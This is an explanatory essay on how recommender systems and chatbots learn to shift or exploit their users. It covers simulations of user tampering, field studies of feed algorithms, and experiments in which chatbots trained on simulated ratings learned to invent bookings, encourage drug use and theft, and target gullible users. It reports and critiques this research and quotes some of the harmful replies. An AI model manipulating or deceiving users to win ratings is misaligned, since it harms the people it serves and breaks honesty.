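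When a system uses this path, Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering. They define tampering as learnable if the system can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Showing that a system exploits tampering requires much stronger evidence, because the system has to be compared with one trained without that effect.

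User tampering also differs from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. A click is worth one point both before and after the user changes, and only the user's chance of clicking changes, so several proposed fixes for reward tampering do not apply to user tampering. One that might is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. However, if the user later became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep following the outdated model.

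Most of the numbers in the example of the seven right-wing articles come from their simulation, but the 10% increase per article is invented. The recommender makes 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. It trains on five users. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, and a moderately left-wing user starts out clicking on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing articles. Two right-wing users have the same rates with left and right swapped. Articles from the opposing side make these four users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The fifth user, a centrist, clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the others, and no article changes this.

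The researchers trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same strategy emerged when the researchers repeated the training, and it also appeared with new simulated users.

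The centrist user effectively serves as a control. The recommender could not change this user's preferences, and its recommendations closely followed them. This is good evidence that the recommender showed left-wing users right-wing articles because of the effect on their preferences.

But tampering earned only about as much as a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training settled on tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well. However, the crude policy also caused some polarization and accidentally benefited from it, since on average about three of its ten random recommendations came from the opposing side.

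### Comparing a shift with a safe one

Krueger and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Evans, wrote their own rules for how users change. Nobody has such rules for real people, so Carroll and colleagues tried to learn them from records of past interactions. In their 2022 paper, a list of numbers uₜ represents a user's preferences at time t, and a list xₜ of the same length represents the item the user chooses. Engagement is the dot product xₜ · uₜ, which is high when the item matches the preferences. A neural network estimates the user's current preferences from the items they have seen and chosen, and predicts their next choice. The researchers can then simulate how the user's preferences would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it, by adding each predicted choice to the record and repeating the process.

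To judge these changes, they define "safe shifts," which are changes that a designer is willing to trust. They use two baselines. In one, preferences do not change at all. In the other, they change as they would if the user received random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The distance between the preferences that develop under a recommender π and the safe ones is:

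D(u^π, u^safe) = Σₜ E[xₜ^π · uₜ^π − xₜ^π · uₜ^safe]

Here xₜ^π is the item that the user chooses under recommender π, uₜ^π is the user's actual preferences at that time, uₜ^safe is what those preferences would have been after a safe shift, and E is an average over possible outcomes. D adds up, over time, the user's actual engagement with each chosen item minus the engagement that the same item would have produced with the safe preferences. It is large when the recommendations suit the user's actual preferences much better than they would have suited the safe ones.

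Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences gradually moved toward whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable and allowed higher engagement. The researchers compared a myopic policy and a long-horizon one, and trained a penalized version of each. The penalized versions earned reward for actual engagement and also for the engagement that their recommendations would have produced under each of the two safe baselines. These are the total scores:

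| Policy | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but the items it led users to choose would have had almost no value to them under their initial preferences. Its sum is 35% lower than the myopic policy's, which is 40% lower than the penalized long-horizon policy's. The myopic policy moved users in the same direction as the unpenalized long-horizon policy, though less far, so a system can change preferences without planning to.

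The comparison with the penalized policy is partly circular, because the researchers trained that policy to maximize the same sum they used to score it. The result shows that the penalty works as designed, but not that the sum captures what is good for users. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the learned model of users, which was less accurate for the more manipulative policy, where accuracy mattered most. When the researchers trained the unpenalized long-horizon policy on simulated interactions, the model estimated its sum at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. For the penalized policy, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52. The model ranked the two policies correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalized one was about twice the true sum.

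### Users built to be changeable

The main objection to all three studies is that the researchers built users whose preferences could change in ways that benefited the system. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news environment happens "by construction." Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on research about social media users, but they call the rule greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues chose their setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. If a feed barely affects real people's preferences, or affects them in ways that don't benefit the system, these algorithms would have as little to exploit as they did with the centrist user.

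I think the studies still establish something about the algorithms.

The Q-learning system learned to polarize users from clicks alone, without being instructed to do so or told that it was possible. The simulations therefore support the claim that if a feed can change its users in a way that increases its reward, ordinary training can discover how. Simulations can't establish whether feeds can do this to real people.

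### What ranking does to people on real platforms

The evidence is strongest on what recommender systems show people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated the tweets without seeing the two sets separately. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

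Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher overall (0.06) and its political tweets lower (−0.18). In Twitter's own A/B tests, however, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement and stated preferences therefore diverged, at least for politics. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's attitudes changed permanently.

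Other studies also concern exposure. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audits with fake accounts and found asymmetries in the partisan content that TikTok recommended to Democratic and Republican accounts. Because the accounts were fake, the audits could not measure changes in opinion. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026).

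Platforms can have a financial reason to show toxic content. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic.

Evidence on attitudes is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on polarization. Changes to reshared posts and to posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect either. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. For ten days, they raised or lowered the amount of antidemocratic and hostile partisan content in the feeds of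 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. This changed affective polarization, meaning how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. More exposure also made people angrier and sadder right away.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed their feeds for up to six months, using one of five algorithms that promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The study found no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change to the platforms themselves might have a larger effect.

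*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a platform's own algorithm can have a lasting effect. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification.

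The accounts that people follow may explain this asymmetry. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds after they turned it off. At the end of the study, chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. This could also explain why the Meta experiment found nothing, since everyone in it may already have been following accounts the algorithm had suggested. But people who chose a chronological feed made up only about a quarter of the sample, and they may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

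### Has a real feed learned to change its users?

None of these experiments shows that a recommender learned to change people because the change increased its reward. In several, the researchers designed the new ranking themselves. Gauthier and colleagues did test X's own algorithm, but their results fit a simpler explanation, that the algorithm only predicted immediate engagement. It favored posts with far more likes and comments, as such a system would. If some of those posts came from persuasive activists, they could shift people's views even if such shifts played no part in training.

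The angry tweets that Milli and colleagues found can also be explained without assuming that Twitter's algorithm was making people angrier over time to get more replies later. According to their paper, the algorithm in April 2023 predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on it. Such a system can learn that anger attracts replies, and so exploit a reaction that people already have.

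One result suggests that X's algorithm was not especially good at maximizing the time people spend on the platform. The feeds that Stray and colleagues designed reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X's algorithm had found the most profitable way to shape its users, it should have been hard for outsiders to beat. But this result covers only desktop use, and X may optimize for something other than time.

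Some platforms may have such a system. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook has used reinforcement learning in its products, and Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta on long-term engagement. Outside researchers can rarely see what a company trains its system to maximize. To test for user tampering, they could look for recommendations that do poorly at first but improve the system's results later by changing the user, then check whether the system stops making them when it can't benefit from the change. None of the field experiments included this test.

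### Which changes are wrong?

Even a proven change in preferences may not be harmful. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often favor removing the incentive, because a system that tries to keep people as they are would also resist changes that come from good arguments.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using random recommendations as the standard for natural change. An experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India, with 8 million users, also suggests that random recommendations are far from neutral. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the platform's ranking with random posts for some users. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because people with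 a greater interest in such posts used the platform less. But those people engaged more with the toxic posts they did find. People therefore react to a random feed too, and their behavior on it doesn't show what they would be like without a recommender.

Ashton and Franklin argue that the standard should come from meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them, or enjoy a film but wish they didn't. A recommender that gradually got this person to enjoy mushrooms would be making a welcome change. An equal change toward a guilty pleasure would be unwelcome, but a measure such as D can't distinguish the two. People also care about how their preferences change, and may resent an interest that someone else engineered even if they would have welcomed it had they chosen to develop it. On this view, influence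 can be manipulative even if the person knows about it.

In practice, it is hard to find out what people's meta-preferences are. Asking whether they want to see more of something is a start, and Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking the tweets in their study by users' answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward users' political opponents stayed about the same. The study had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger selection might give a better result. Still, people's considered answers can favor a one-sided feed, and a designer who thinks this is bad for them needs a reason other than their stated wishes.

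Ashton and Franklin also suggest asking users for consent. If a recommender could predict how a video would change someone's preferences, it could display a warning first, much like a film's content rating. They concede that a system might get around this by changing users' meta-preferences, and they leave open how easy that would be. Consent is also a kind of user feedback, so a recommender trained to obtain it could manipulate users into giving it.

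## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on simulated users?

Unlike a recommender, a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can lead it to produce flattery, bad advice or lies. Williams and colleagues tested this by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users, which were language models playing the user's role. In all four of their settings, including the booking assistant, the chatbot learned harmful ways to earn higher ratings.

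### How the training worked

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with earlier safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The current chatbot holds conversations with simulated users, each beginning from a different starting prompt.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Every 160 conversations therefore provide ten positive and ten negative examples, and the other 140 have no effect on training.
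4. An update to the weights makes the replies in the positive examples more likely and those in the negative examples less likely. The updated chatbot then starts the next round.

The score for a reply is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rating model gives to each. If the model gives a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. The researchers derived the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from these scores because language models were very bad at following instructions to react only occasionally, as real users do.

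The update uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples labeled only as good or bad, such as replies that users gave a thumbs up or down. For a prompt x and a reply y, let h = log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference version of it. h is positive if the reply has become more likely. Let z be the average drift of the model's replies away from the reference version. Training tries to increase σ(β(h − z)) for good replies and σ(β(z − h)) for bad ones, where β is a positive constant and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because the curve flattens at both ends, the update has less effect on a reply whose probability has already changed a lot in the intended direction. KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it.

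Training continued until the average score stopped rising. The researchers then examined the checkpoint with the highest score, since a company would probably choose that one.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played most of the users, rating the replies and writing the users' later messages. In the action-advice setting, Llama's ratings were not realistic enough, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce the ratings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 starting prompts for each of 28 topics, or "sub-environments." Each of the 12 therapy topics had a second set of the same size for users who give sound feedback, which brought the total to 128,000 prompts. No prompt appeared twice in training, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorizing answers.

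| Setting | Topics | Starting prompts | Chatbot replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, including gambling, drinking and violence | 76,800 | 1 |
| Booking assistance | 4: flights, hotels, restaurants and events | 12,800 | 2 |
| Action advice | 8, including smoking and skipping medication | 25,600 | 2 |
| Political questions | 4: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users | 12,800 | 1 |

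The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate conversations from 1 to 10 for qualities such as harm and deception, and classed a conversation as problematic if its rating was in the upper half of the scale. In the action-advice setting, they counted how often the simulated user went on to take the harmful action.

### What the chatbots learned

In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or stealing, and the chatbot sees notes on the user's history and character. The original model warned users about the consequences. After training on users who wanted support for their plans, it stopped mentioning consequences and encouraged the users instead. In one sample reply that Williams and colleagues published, it told a chef with a history of heroin addiction, who was nervous about a food critic's visit, that a small dose was a great idea. It told a pharmacist who was thinking of stealing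 medication to pay for gambling that this was more like a temporary loan, and gave advice on avoiding detection.

In follow-up runs where half of the therapy users gave gameable feedback, the share of harmful replies to those users reached 100% on the worst topics. On milder topics such as overspending, GPT-4o-mini counted encouragement as harmful only if it could also see a note describing the user as gullible, so the measured rates for those topics are too low.

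In the booking assistance task, the booking tool always fails, and the trained chatbot responded with three tactics. Sometimes it lied outright. When a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival, the original model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again, while the trained model invented a three-day pass for $50 and offered to book it. At other times, the trained model tried to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or it ignored the failure and asked for more details.

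Inventing a pass broke the chatbot's written instructions, which prohibited giving any ticket details that had not come from a successful use of the tool. But the instructions also said that customers could not see errors and would not know about one unless the chatbot mentioned it, which comes close to suggesting that it keep quiet. The lies are therefore better evidence of emergent manipulation than the silence about errors.

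In the action-advice setting, simulated users are unsure whether to do something risky. After the chatbot's first reply, a language model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience and can give the next reply a higher rating. In one conversation, the trained chatbot told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug surely wouldn't make much difference. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. The original model had already given some problematic replies in this setting. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action, partly because the chatbot left out the drawbacks.

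Action advice is the setting most like the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, because the chatbot earns its reward by changing what the user does. In the other three settings, it mostly exploits tastes and blind spots that users already have. Williams and colleagues therefore call what they found "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes in people, such as preference shifts, which they did not test.

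On political questions, the chatbot learned to infer users' views from how they phrased a question and then to agree strongly. The original model was already quite sycophantic on these questions, so training mainly made it more so. When asked whether violence is sometimes necessary for social change, a trained chatbot praised Stalin for crushing dissent and called deaths the price of greatness. Only one of the four groups of users received particularly problematic replies such as this one.

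### How quickly and widely the behavior spread

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the training used only one conversation in eight. It also emerged with the other algorithm the researchers tried, which only imitates the best-rated conversations, so it didn't depend on the negative examples. That algorithm was slower and less reliable.

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and problematic behavior rose significantly in these too. They spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma, so they regard the increases as a lower bound. Even the largest of these models is small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might find tactics that win good feedback sooner, or its safety training might be harder to undo, and this experiment can't show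 which.

Behavior that a chatbot learned on some topics carried over easily to related topics it had not trained on, and sometimes to a different setting. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about failed bookings, although nobody had rewarded it for false confirmations. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings from one product could therefore find new problems in another.

In exploratory runs, training on conversations of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behavior compared with one or two steps, and training became unstable. Williams and colleagues think their method was not good enough at long conversations, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. A lie about a booking doesn't require planning ahead anyway, because the chatbot gets the reward immediately.

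### Did the researchers build the result in?

Simulated users reward whatever their instructions describe. If those instructions ask for bad behavior, it is no surprise that training produces it. How far this objection applies depends on the setting, because the instructions to the rating models differed:

- In therapy talk, a gameable user on the overspending topic wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The user also hates replies that refuse to engage.
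- In political questions, the user prefers replies that match their ideology.
- In action advice, the user is emotional and rates replies by feeling, and the simulation makes the harmful choice feel good.
- In booking assistance, the user doesn't like errors.

The objection is largely right for therapy talk and political questions. The researchers specified what the simulated users liked, and the chatbot learned to provide it. If the method works at all, a chatbot rated by users who want support for overspending will come to support it. But this did not fully determine the outcome. Safety training could have prevented the change, or the chatbot might never have produced a harmful reply by chance for the ratings to reinforce. The instructions also did not require anything as extreme as advice on concealing a theft.

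The booking assistance task is much better evidence. Most people dislike errors, and the rating instructions do not mention lies or false confirmations. The lie also works on customers who are not gullible. However, the tool fails every time, which is unrealistic. If it failed once in a thousand bookings, the model would have far fewer examples to learn from, but lying would raise the rating just as much each time the tool did fail.

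Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. They also argue that the simulated ratings only have to resemble those of a small minority of real users, since the chatbot learned to harm gameable therapy users even when only 2% of users were gameable. Testing this on real people would have meant repeatedly releasing the chatbots and collecting new ratings, which would be very costly and could be unethical in settings like these.

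The argument about minorities is good, but it depends on the minority's ratings being consistent enough to learn from. Each simulated user rates every reply by a consistent standard, whereas real people seldom rate replies and do so for many different reasons. More data can make up for this noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much a company would need.

User ratings were also the only reward in the main experiment. A company would normally combine them with other rewards, such as rewards for accuracy, and whether lying still increased the total reward would depend on how each was weighted. (The researchers also tried mixing safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce the harm.) The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models can learn to exploit gameable feedback through training, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in a real product.

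### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) defined their simulated users by short biographies and did not make them want a particular kind of bad advice. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

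In El and Zou's experiments, the model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each read both messages, commented on them and voted for one. The researchers tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most personas voted for, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the comments of all 20 personas. Both methods used one pass through the training data.

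The researchers then tested each model on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked every message against its source material and flagged problems. The rates below are averages over three runs of this check. GPT-4o's labels mostly matched human labels on 100 examples, but were less reliable for encouragement of harmful behavior. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. "False claims" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

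| Task | Model and method | Gain | False claims, before → after | Other flagged content, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57%) | |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% (+6%) | |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) | |
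| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22%) | Populism: 26.69% → 30.01% (+13%) |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | Populism: 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) | Populism: 23.02% → 24.45% (+6%) |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) | Populism: 23.02% → 24.97% (+9%) |
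| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139%) | Harmful encouragement: 1.60% → 1.69% (+6%) |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | Harmful encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% (−15%) | Harmful encouragement: 0.98% → 1.24% (+27%) |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) | Harmful encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

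Two of the three comparisons in the abstract combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain came from Llama with text feedback, while both increases came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

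Some of the percentage increases amount to very few messages. The 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation is about three extra flagged pitches out of 1,024. In two of the three runs of the check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other run. The clearest result is Qwen's disinformation on social media with text feedback, which rose from about 17 posts to about 49 and hardly varied between runs.

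The flagged content also varies in seriousness. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. Another changed the number of deaths in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The most common category was populism, such as a candidate's promise to oppose the radical left's assault on the Constitution. El and Zou count populism as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues and divides people. But a campaign statement can be populist without deceiving anyone, so these cases are weaker evidence of manipulation than the invented facts.

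Llama's disinformation on social media fell with both methods, even as its posts became more popular. Competing for an audience therefore doesn't always push a model toward falsehood. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and the amount may have fallen because the audience preferred a style of post that happened to contain fewer invented details.

The results also depended on the makeup of the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates generally rose at least as much as before. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell by about 6%. So the models could become more persuasive without becoming less truthful, at least in the election task.

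### What real people preferred

El and Zou also checked one of the gains with human participants. They showed them pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. If they had no preference, a result this far from half would occur by chance about once in 6,000 times. The simulated audience had chosen the trained model's text at almost the same rate, 55.9%.

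This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make text more appealing to real people, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false claims. GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if every one of those pitches had won its comparison, they would have added 1.3 points to the win rate. Unless the check missed a great many false claims, most of the six-point gain must come from something else, such as livelier writing.

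The false claims may therefore be a side effect of making pitches more vivid and specific, which leaves more room for invented details. Readers who never see the product description can't penalize those details. The booking assistant, by contrast, gets its rating because of the lie itself. To test whether false claims help a pitch win, researchers could compare how often flagged and unflagged pitches win. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to catch and punish a fabrication, which would weaken the effect.

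The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

### When the reward comes from the company

The training experiments in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the August 2026 paper behind KnownLieBench, seem to point the other way. Rewarding Llama-3.1-8B for outcomes that favored the company, or for dialogues that a judge model had labeled as lies, did not significantly increase how often it lied to customers. The researchers used three methods: imitating the best dialogues; preference optimization, which makes the better of two dialogues more likely relative to the worse; and online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new dialogues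 as it trains. The table gives the share of cases in which the model lied under pressure:

| What earned the reward | Method | Before | After | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred outcome | Imitation | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 |
| Company's preferred outcome | Preference optimization | 51% | 50% | −8 to +8 |
| Company's preferred outcome | Online reinforcement learning | 51% | 53% | −6 to +10 |
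| Lying | Imitation | 47% | 52% | −4 to +13 |
| Lying | Preference optimization | 47% | 55% | −1 to +15 |

The intervals still include moderate increases, especially when lying itself earned the reward. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 21% to between 23% and 25%, with even wider intervals.

The setup could detect a decrease in lying. When the researchers rewarded the outcome the customer was owed and trained by imitation, Llama's rate of lying fell from 51% to 40%, and the interval for the change excluded zero. But about half of the original model's dialogues already reached that outcome, far more than reached the one the company preferred, so the model had many more examples to imitate when it was trained toward honesty.

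Training could also change how often the lies succeeded. In control dialogues, where the agent was under no pressure from the company, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% after the model imitated dialogues labeled as lies. It rose almost as much, to 76%, after the model imitated dialogues labeled as honest. The reward for lying therefore can't explain the increase, which probably came from practice on this kind of dialogue.

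These results don't contradict those of Williams and colleagues, because the reward in these experiments never came from the customer. An agent in KnownLieBench chooses the final action, so it can give a customer store credit instead of a refund without lying. A reward for that outcome favors denying the refund, whether or not the agent is honest about it. The booking assistant can change only what the customer believes, because its tool has failed.

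The two experiments also differed greatly in how much training could build on its earlier results. In KnownLieBench, imitation and preference optimization used dialogues from the original model, so neither could build on a version that had already become slightly more deceptive. Online reinforcement learning could, but it ran for only 50 steps with small updates. Williams and colleagues collected new conversations from the latest chatbot in every round, so manipulation could develop gradually.

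## How does a model learn to single out gullible users?

In the main experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users gave gameable feedback, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful replies while still responding appropriately to the other 98%.

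### Two kinds of simulated user

For each therapy user, the chatbot saw notes, labeled as its memory, that included a list of character traits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these notes. Its instructions were to give gameable users traits implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and easy to convince, and to give other users traits implying independence.

The two kinds of user also rated replies differently. Gameable users rated replies highly when the chatbot approved of what they wanted to do, while the others did so when it discouraged them, for example by telling them not to overspend. The "gullible" users were therefore people who rewarded approval and whose notes happened to mention gullibility. The contrast is sharper than in real life, where many people want some honesty and some reassurance.

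The researchers varied the share of users who were gameable, testing 100%, 50%, 10% and 2%. According to their post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the share made almost no difference to how much harm those users received.

In one example, a chatbot trained with 2% gameable users received two nearly identical sets of notes about Mateo, a 35-year-old restaurant owner who had yelled at his sous chef, snapped at his wife and wanted to control his anger. His message was the same each time, and only his character traits differed. In the version where he was receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised him for recognizing the harm and asked what might be causing his anger. In the version where he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, it called his staff and family weak and incompetent and told him that his wife needed to be more submissive.

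Two traits in the notes about a user were enough to reverse a trained model's advice. Without any notes, the model strongly advised a user who had never tried methamphetamine against the drug. It recommended the drug when the researchers added notes describing the user as dependent on the chatbot's guidance and inclined to treat its words as absolute truth. When the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the model answered that it never was.

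### When the notes don't mention gullibility

A model might already associate the word "gullible" with people who are easy to exploit, which would make the experiment too easy. The researchers therefore tried four other ways of distinguishing the groups, with half of the users gameable:

| Difference between gameable and other users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Favorite color in the notes: red for gameable users, blue for others | Targeted users who liked red, and learned this faster than with the original notes |
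| Fairly clear differences in the first message, with no notes | Learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original notes |
| Subtle differences in the first message, with no notes | Struggled to tell users apart from one message, but did better after a second |
| None at the start, so only later messages could differ | Learned the harmful behavior but often misjudged users: 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of the others |

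The color test is the most informative because liking red doesn't suggest that someone wants encouragement to gamble, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. The researchers suggest that the original notes slowed learning because a model may be especially careful with someone described as gullible, and so try fewer harmful replies.

The messages in the second test look more like those a real chatbot would receive. One gameable user who was trying to quit smoking was asking for permission to smoke, wondering whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible. A user from the other group described feeling ashamed of smoking with a baby on the way, but didn't ask for permission.

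### Why a small minority is enough

An example with invented numbers shows why training rewards targeting. Suppose an honest reply earns an average reward of 0.6 from everyone. A harmful reply earns 0.9 from the 2% of users who are gameable and 0.2 from the rest.

| Chatbot's behavior | Reward from gameable users (2%) | Reward from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 0.9 not available; earns 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
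| Harmful to everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

Targeting gets the highest reward, but only 0.006 more than honesty. If these rewards were the share of replies that get a thumbs up, a company running an A/B test would need about 100,000 ratings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Training can pick up this difference much more easily, because each update makes a particular reply more or less likely after a particular conversation, rather than working on the overall average. In a conversation with a gameable user, the harmful reply's advantage is 0.3, however rare such users are. By the formula given earlier, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the harmful reply against the honest one by e³, or about 20. With other users, it would divide those odds by e⁴, or about 55.

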